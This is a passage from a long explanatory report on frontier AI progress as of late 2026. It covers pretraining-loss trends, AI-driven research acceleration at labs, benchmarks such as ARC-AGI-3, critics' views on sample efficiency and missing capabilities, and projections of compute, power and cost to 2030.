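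The open models in Ivanov's study allow a partial check. Ivanov measured their log-perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely and each gave the same main result, which makes Ord's explanation less likely. But the 19 models came from many companies, and OpenAI could have shifted its training toward code much more sharply in 2026 than those companies did.

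Changes in how models split text into tokens could also distort the curve. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose the old one split a word into two tokens with a loss of 0.9 each, and the new one treats it as a single token with a loss of 1.8. The model predicts the word equally well, but its loss per token has doubled. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its models may have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the figures suggest, and the new tokenizer may have caused part of the plateau. That change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

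Microsoft avoided this problem in one comparison by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which it says is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is good evidence that a loss well below the plateau isn't unique to OpenAI, although both companies might have trained on more code.

### Acceleration inside the labs

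METR's researchers also spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to study whether the company is improving its models faster than before. In a report published on November 5, 2026, they concluded that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate.

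The result depends partly on three internal models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the released models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to people. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster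 growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Naam argues that Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other cautions from the report. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR considered informal polls, in which employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, very weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Kaplan's co-authors on the 2020 scaling law, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" in a statement quoted in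 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Direct measurements of AI's contribution to research give conflicting results. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But this result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026), and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

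Another METR test found much smaller gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a version that people had already refined through dozens of steps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1 and 1.5 percent, and the gains of two older models were random noise. People spend roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent, so the best agents were, at best, in the same cost range as people and far from transforming the research. Labs have stronger models now. The contest also measures AI working alone, while METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant.

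### Benchmarks and daily work

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2025, *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year. But METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that with so much noise, the latest acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

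The result also depends on how much reliability METR requires. Claude Mythos could handle tasks of about 16 hours at 50 percent success but, according to Naam, only about 4 hours at 80 percent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that much of the recent gain probably came from combining models with tools such as code interpreters and verification programs. If so, the task-length trend partly measures progress in the software around the network.

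Naam compares the benchmark with data on how agents perform in real work at Google and OpenAI. After Naam adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of this gap is expected, because METR times people who are generally skilled, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. The rest is probably because benchmarks consist of tidy tasks that a program can grade. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Google has published its figure for only one period, so outsiders can't tell how fast it is growing.

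Naam's evidence is strong against forecasts that treat benchmark hours as working hours. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because large improvements on harder tasks can leave a measurement based on an 80 percent success threshold unchanged. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Both rates are still far below 80 percent, so these gains would not change such a measurement. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

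### Reading a stall from a curve

Reasoning models kept improving quickly while OpenAI's pretraining loss appeared stuck at GPT-4's level through late 2025. The loss began to fall again within months, so the plateau was a poor forecast even for pretraining. Showing that frontier AI has stalled would require the loss, capability indexes and success rates in real work to flatten together for longer than companies take to build new data centers. None of these measures is flat now, although the WeirdML index shows that progress need not accelerate on every kind of task.

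The curves can't show whether progress came from deep learning in general or from the transformer. Each point is a finished model, and OpenAI may have changed the compute, data, training procedure and architecture between points. A larger run of the same transformer would bend the curve downward, but so would a switch to a hybrid or to a design that nobody outside OpenAI has seen. The plateau could likewise have come from a shortage of chips, a limit of the data or a weakness in the architecture that OpenAI has since fixed. If a new architecture caused the 2026 acceleration, people who thought in 2024 that the transformer was reaching its limits were partly right.

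Closed labs could settle much of this by publishing the compute, data mixture and layer types along with each loss. The Microsoft comparison comes closest so far because it holds the test text and tokenizer constant, but readers still need to know how the two models differ internally. Researchers would also have to train both designs on the same text, since Patel and Han found at small scale that better data contributed more than better model recipes.

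## Comparison with human learning, and what critics say is missing

Frontier models keep improving, but they need far more data than a person does to reach the same level of skill. Many doubts about whether current methods can reach human-level AI start from this gap in sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data. Critics disagree about what would close the gap, and several of the solutions they propose are themselves deep learning methods.

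### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in June 2026 that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years with 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

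Estimates of how much more practice AI needs than humans depend heavily on what is counted, as driving shows. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, according to Patel. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, according to the publication Transformer. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or over 300,000 times as much practice. But the teenager also has 16 years of experience of how objects move, and counting the roughly 93,000 waking hours in those years cuts the ratio to about 70. Patel thinks that AI needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data even after this correction, which is plausible only if the billions of miles Waymo has driven in simulation also count. Waymo's cars also drove many of their miles after they could drive well, so the total overstates how much practice they needed.

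Even after pretraining, models need much more practice than people to learn a new skill. Dwarkesh Patel points out that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and scoring rules. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook problem once or twice. The experts are needed because a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all fail. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 tries, a batch of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing no successes.

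### Evolution, the senses and model size

One reply is that evolution did the pretraining for humans, so it's unfair to count only one lifetime of learning. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store the brain's trained connections. It takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. He suggests that evolution found good learning rules and loss functions instead.

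This counts against the claim that people are born with knowledge comparable to a trained model's. But it doesn't show that evolution contributed little, because a short rule can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. The built-in rule about rotation did so in the materials experiments of Trikha and colleagues, and it takes only a few lines to write down. If evolution found several rules this useful, the gap between people and neural networks reflects a better inductive bias in people, and engineers might find something similar for neural networks.

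A child also sees and touches things. Patel estimates that counting sensory input raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. But he argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is good evidence that no single sense supplies the missing data, but weaker evidence that the senses together don't, since a blind child still hears and touches, and a deaf child still sees.

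The last reply is that bigger models learn more from each token, and the brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, is bigger than any model. The Chinchilla formula, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, can test this. At the best balance for a given amount of compute, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss, and the data could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Dwarkesh Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula comes from models much smaller than today's, but its constants would have to be wildly wrong for size alone to explain a factor of thousands in data.

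### One training run for millions of users

A company trains a model once and then copies it. If a model trained on 100 trillion tokens serves 100 million people, its training took a million tokens per user, half a percent of what one person takes in while growing up. Patel compares the model to a programmer who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming competent. Nobody would train such a person, because they could work on only one project at a time, but copies of a model can use the same training in billions of sessions.

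The inefficiency therefore doesn't refute the claim that deep learning is a general method, since that claim allows for as much data as the task needs. But it does limit the method to tasks for which someone can get the data. The cost of the data can be spread over many uses for common tasks, such as building a spreadsheet or fixing a typical bug, but not when only one company has the problem or the work changes every week. It is unclear how much office work is like that, and the amount varies a good deal by job.

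### Six views of what is missing

| Critic | What is missing | Kind of remedy | What their own systems use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | A model of how the physical world responds to actions | Mainly a training objective | Neural networks, and V-JEPA 2 is a transformer |
| François Chollet, Ndea | The ability to adapt to new kinds of problem | Program search, outside deep learning | Search with neural networks to guide it |
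| Rich Sutton | Learning from experience that never stops | A training method and objective | Neural networks with modified backpropagation |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Generalization as good as a person's | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI | Next-generation architectures | An architecture | New neural networks, in development |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit rules and symbols | Symbolic programs joined to neural networks | No current system, but the hybrids he praises include language models |

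Only Tworek's criticism is mainly about the transformer. Chollet and Marcus challenge the claim that deep learning is a general learning method, while LeCun and Sutton object mostly to what networks learn from and when. It isn't clear which of these groups Sutskever belongs in.

### LeCun and world models

LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can predict the physical world. He argued that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is not. He said no company has a fully self-driving car, or a robot that can do a task without training for it, although any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports on the talk. A month earlier, at Sciences Po in Paris, he called language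 models very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

LeCun's version of a world model is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. In a video of a car passing behind a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf will move. Its loss goes up when it is wrong, even though the leaves' movement is unpredictable. In JEPA, one network, the encoder, turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers. A second network uses that list to predict the numbers the encoder would give for the hidden part. The loss is the difference between the predicted numbers and the encoder's numbers for the hidden part, so the encoder can ignore the leaves and keep track of the car.

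The encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same numbers for every video, but those numbers would carry no information about the videos. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, avoids this by taking its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly.

Both the encoder and the predictor in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, from which it learned to predict the effects of the arm's movements. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose result is closest to a picture of the goal, and makes the first move. Robots using it moved unfamiliar objects.

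The 62 hours are impressive, but the million hours of video equal about 170 years of waking life. The result resembles what happens with language models, which also learn new tasks quickly after an enormous amount of pretraining. It doesn't yet show that JEPA is close to a child's sample efficiency. On planning, *Transformer* notes that agents can so far use world models to simulate actions only in fairly short, specific tasks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to take the idea further at his startup. If he succeeds with a larger system of this kind, even the case for the transformer might look stronger.

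### Chollet and problems nobody has seen before

In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained network as a big curve fitted to data, or a database that can blend its entries but can't add new ones. For example, after ChatGPT's release, people asked it whether 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, and for months it answered that they weigh the same, which is the answer to the well-known trick question about one kilo of each. He also reports that language models without a calculator add numbers with only about 70 percent accuracy, and argues that smooth curves are poorly suited to step-by-step rules such as carrying a digit.

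François Chollet writes that a deep network might need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people needed only a few because they had worked out the physics. He proposes program search, in which a system looks for a short program that explains its examples, and a neural network suggests which programs to try first.

Some of this is out of date. Chollet's argument about addition applies mainly to a network that has to answer in one pass, and the theorems on chain of thought show that writing out steps removes that limit in principle. He also gave people a way to test his broader claim that scaling had brought no progress on adapting to novelty.

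ARC-AGI, the benchmark he introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. As The Decoder explains in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

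(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent, so trying everything doesn't pay. In effect, the benchmark measures sample efficiency on a new task.

| Model | When | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
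|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The spring figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Scores also rose on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In the annual contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the best score went from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. The 2025 entries cost only about $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 percent.

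In the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other setup, OpenAI's software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The official test had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI then ran the 38.3 percent test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use but ruled out software built for the benchmark. Software built for specific games does badly on others. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the program's designers knew and zero on one they didn't.

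GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that a frozen network can only look things up. A defender of Chollet could reply that the model was searching for a program, as he had recommended, but a neural network did the searching and, by any reasonable definition, most of the problem-solving. The result therefore favors the claim that deep learning is a general learning method.

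There are two reasons to be careful with ARC-AGI-3 scores. The scoring formula counts moves but not thinking, and a full run cost OpenAI's model about $19,000. Developers have also been able to train on similar games since the format became public. The researcher Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When one of Ning's games combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that type of game. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark, which will require new ideas, in early 2027.

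Program search works to a degree without a neural network. AlexNot, the program that Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either part alone. The 2026 winner scored almost three times as high with open-source AI models, according to its team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

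### Sutton and frozen weights

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen when it acts. He argued that the model therefore has no goal in the world and cannot be surprised by it. He wants agents that act, observe the result and keep learning for as long as they run.

Most of today's models don't update their weights after training ends. Anything a model picks up while working for someone stays in its context, the text it can currently read. A new employee gets better over months at a job, but a model starts each conversation with the same weights and loses what it learned in earlier conversations unless somebody saved it as text.

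Continual learning means updating the weights as new experience arrives, and the main obstacle is forgetting. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, gradient descent changes only w₁, which rises to 3, and the network now outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't reach them. Mixing old examples in with the new ones solves the problem but requires repeating a lot of training.

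Frozen weights also keep costs down, because thousands of users can share one copy of a model on the same chips. If every customer's copy learned separately, a company would have to store and load different weights for each customer.

A network trained on one task after another can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about as good as a network with no hidden layers. This is the most damaging evidence here against ordinary deep learning, because the problem comes from gradient descent itself and has nothing to do with language models. But the network kept learning when they continually reset a tiny share of its least-used units to fresh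 random values.

Researchers tried several ways to reduce forgetting in 2025. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues gave a language model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on older questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent after ordinary training on the same facts and 71 percent with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on.

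Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught a model to write its own study notes about a passage and then train on them. Without seeing the passage again, it answered 47.0 percent of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. As it studied more passages, it remembered earlier ones less well. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues built a transformer that sees only a short window of text but keeps training on a document as it reads. As documents got longer, it improved as much as a model with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. The model had only 3 billion parameters, though, and it keeps what it learns for only one document.

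The largest gains of 2026 came from better records kept outside the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol improved fivefold on ARC-AGI-3 by keeping its reasoning and summarizing its past, with no change to the network. Fox and co-authors won first place in the contest's paper track by letting a model search with code through the full history of what it had seen and done. Tycho, an agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, solved all the public demonstration games. It builds a small program that simulates the game it is playing, tests the program against what it observes and uses it to plan. Such programs are a kind of world model, but the games are the kind of predictable environment where LeCun expects language models to do well.

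If such records work as well for a year in an office as they do for an hour in a game, freezing the weights may matter much less than Sutton thinks. The ARC results can't show whether they do, because a game ends within a few hundred moves, while a career produces far more text than a model can reread before each decision.

### Sutskever, Tworek and the return to research

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks another age of research has begun, "just with big computers," as quoted in the publication Transformer. In a November 2025 interview, he said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalize much worse than people.

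He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He argued that models resemble the first student because companies train them on so many problems like those in the tests. He offered this as an explanation for why models did so well on benchmarks but less well in practical work.

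Sutskever later clarified that he expects scaling to keep producing improvements, though something important will still be missing. People often wrongly cite him as evidence that progress is about to stop. His view is compatible with everything that has happened in 2026, which also makes it hard to test. He hasn't disclosed what he thinks is missing, so nobody can tell whether it would replace deep learning or only add a term to a loss function.

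Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models and left in January 2026, is betting on next-generation architectures. He thinks the big labs all follow much the same recipe, and his view deserves attention because he built part of that recipe. But Moonshot and Alibaba have released hybrids, which shows that labs do change their architectures when a better one is ready.

### Marcus and the Riemann proof

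On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Within a day, volunteers had rebuilt it dozens of times and run it through several independent checkers. They certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

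The proof is the best reply to the argument from sample efficiency. Claude read far more mathematics than any person could, and then helped prove a result that no person had proved. Poor sample efficiency evidently doesn't stop a model from contributing to new results at the top of a field.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, calls the result amazing but argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The project also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Both are symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and do not learn from data. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with such systems. He compares the proof to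 Deep Blue's 1997 victory in chess, which did not carry over to much else.

Marcus is right that the checker was essential. If a model got 99.99 percent of 17 million lines right, 1,700 lines would still be wrong, and no person could find them all. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as an older, hyper-literal kind of computing. Neural networks work very differently. Marcus also has a point about Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood.

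But a proof checker can only reject steps, so something else has to propose them. Lean had existed for over a decade without anyone using it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the main change by 2026 was the language model. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" after he chose the approach and that it supplied key steps, some of which he doesn't yet fully understand, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and plays unfamiliar games.

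Marcus's better argument is that fields such as medicine, business and robotics have nothing like Lean. Much of the software that AI now writes also lacks a complete check, since tests miss some errors. Comparable results in a field where mistakes take months to show up, such as drug development, would be strong evidence that the networks can work without a symbolic checker.

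## Projections of inputs, expert surveys and forecasts

Companies plan to keep scaling their models, which requires chips, electricity, money and data. Analysts mostly expect these inputs to keep growing until 2030, but several expect training compute to grow more slowly in the last few years of the decade. Labs would then depend more on better methods, including better architectures.

### What a training run in 2030 would need

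The best-known projection, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024), gives a central estimate that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations will be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which exceeded GPT-2's by a similar factor. The table gives the range for each limit on scaling. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when the projection came out.

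| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

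The last limit exists because gradient descent takes its steps one after another. Processing more text in each step hardly helps beyond a certain amount, so a larger model needs more steps and therefore more time to train.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a shorter number format to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

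### The first two years of the projection

Construction has kept up with the projection so far. The largest known data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*, 2026). The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (Epoch AI, *AI scaling*). Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027. Nine months at that rate would total about 4 × 10^28 operations, a fifth of the projected run, and three years would still be left.

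One company would still need several such sites. By the projection's ratio, 2 × 10^29 operations take about 22 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's ranking of the largest sites expected in 2030, published in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, the top five total 22 million H100-equivalents but belong to different companies. More sites will probably join the list, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes only about two years to build.

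The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centers worldwide. Their power capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026 and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In 2024, Epoch AI estimated about 30 gigawatts for AI in the United States by 2030. OpenAI says it has already reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts in the US, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the total includes contracts, so much of that capacity may not be running yet.

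It is harder to tell whether the training runs themselves are on track. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is almost exactly what fourfold annual growth since GPT-4 would give for July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. The same trend would have reached about 3.6 × 10^27 by December 2026, but no company has disclosed a run that large. If Grok 4 still holds the record, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold in each of the next four years to reach 2 × 10^29. A larger run may exist, since labs disclose little about their training. The 2024 projection covered only what would be feasible, and companies may prefer to use their chips for serving customers, experiments and reinforcement learning.

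### Why compute growth may slow

Some of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, and runs can't get much longer. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029).

The useful length of a training run is limited because starting earlier means using older methods and chips. If methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, the same money buys 4.05 times as much effective compute after a year's wait. A run that lasts T years and must finish by a fixed date then delivers effective compute in proportion to T/4.05^T, which is largest when T is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Starting any earlier reduces the total. If training compute is growing fivefold a year, growth falls to about 3.6-fold once run length stops contributing,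 unless companies add chips faster.

If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the largest runs will need a quickly rising share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, a leading training run uses about 2.5 percent of installed AI computing capacity while it is running. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. At those rates, with run length fixed, the share reaches about 5 percent in 2027 and then nearly doubles every year to more than a third in 2030. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Labs can increase their share for a few years, but probably not enough for one run to use a third of the total. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs a much smaller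 share, so the 2024 projection could come true even if the trend behind it slows.

Money sets a similar limit. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI infrastructure spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and could grow by another 75 percent in 2026, according to W.Media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030*. The cost of a single run can't grow twice as fast as total spending for long. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, which investors would pay only if they expected large revenues. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues note in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the railroad and dot-com booms ended in downturns after companies overspent. The IEA also warns in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data-center growth will be sensitive to market sentiment.

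The world will probably have enough electricity, but not always where data centers are planned. The IEA's latest outlook projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. A 6-gigawatt training run lasting nine months would use about 39 terawatt-hours, or 4 percent of the 2030 total. But planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Tom's Hardware) reports that transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power plants. The IEA also expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to last for years.

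The argument that compute scaling will slow because bigger clusters take longer to build has weakened. Epoch AI made it in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* makes the most pessimistic case. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that another increase as large as the one since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years instead of six. If the slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, as these durations imply, growth would fall from fourfold a year to about 1.5-fold.

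### What a slowdown would do to progress

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency twofold, so effective compute grows eightfold. If compute growth then falls to 1.5-fold, the growth of effective compute depends on where the efficiency gains come from.

If efficiency gains are independent of compute, efficiency still doubles every year and effective compute grows threefold (1.5 × 2). If they depend wholly on compute, efficiency grows as the square root of compute, because each quadrupling of compute has been doubling efficiency. With 1.5 times the compute, efficiency then grows by a factor of only about 1.22, and effective compute by about 1.8.

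| Compute growth a year | Efficiency gains from growing compute | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Any share | 2.0-fold | 8.0-fold | 3.3 |
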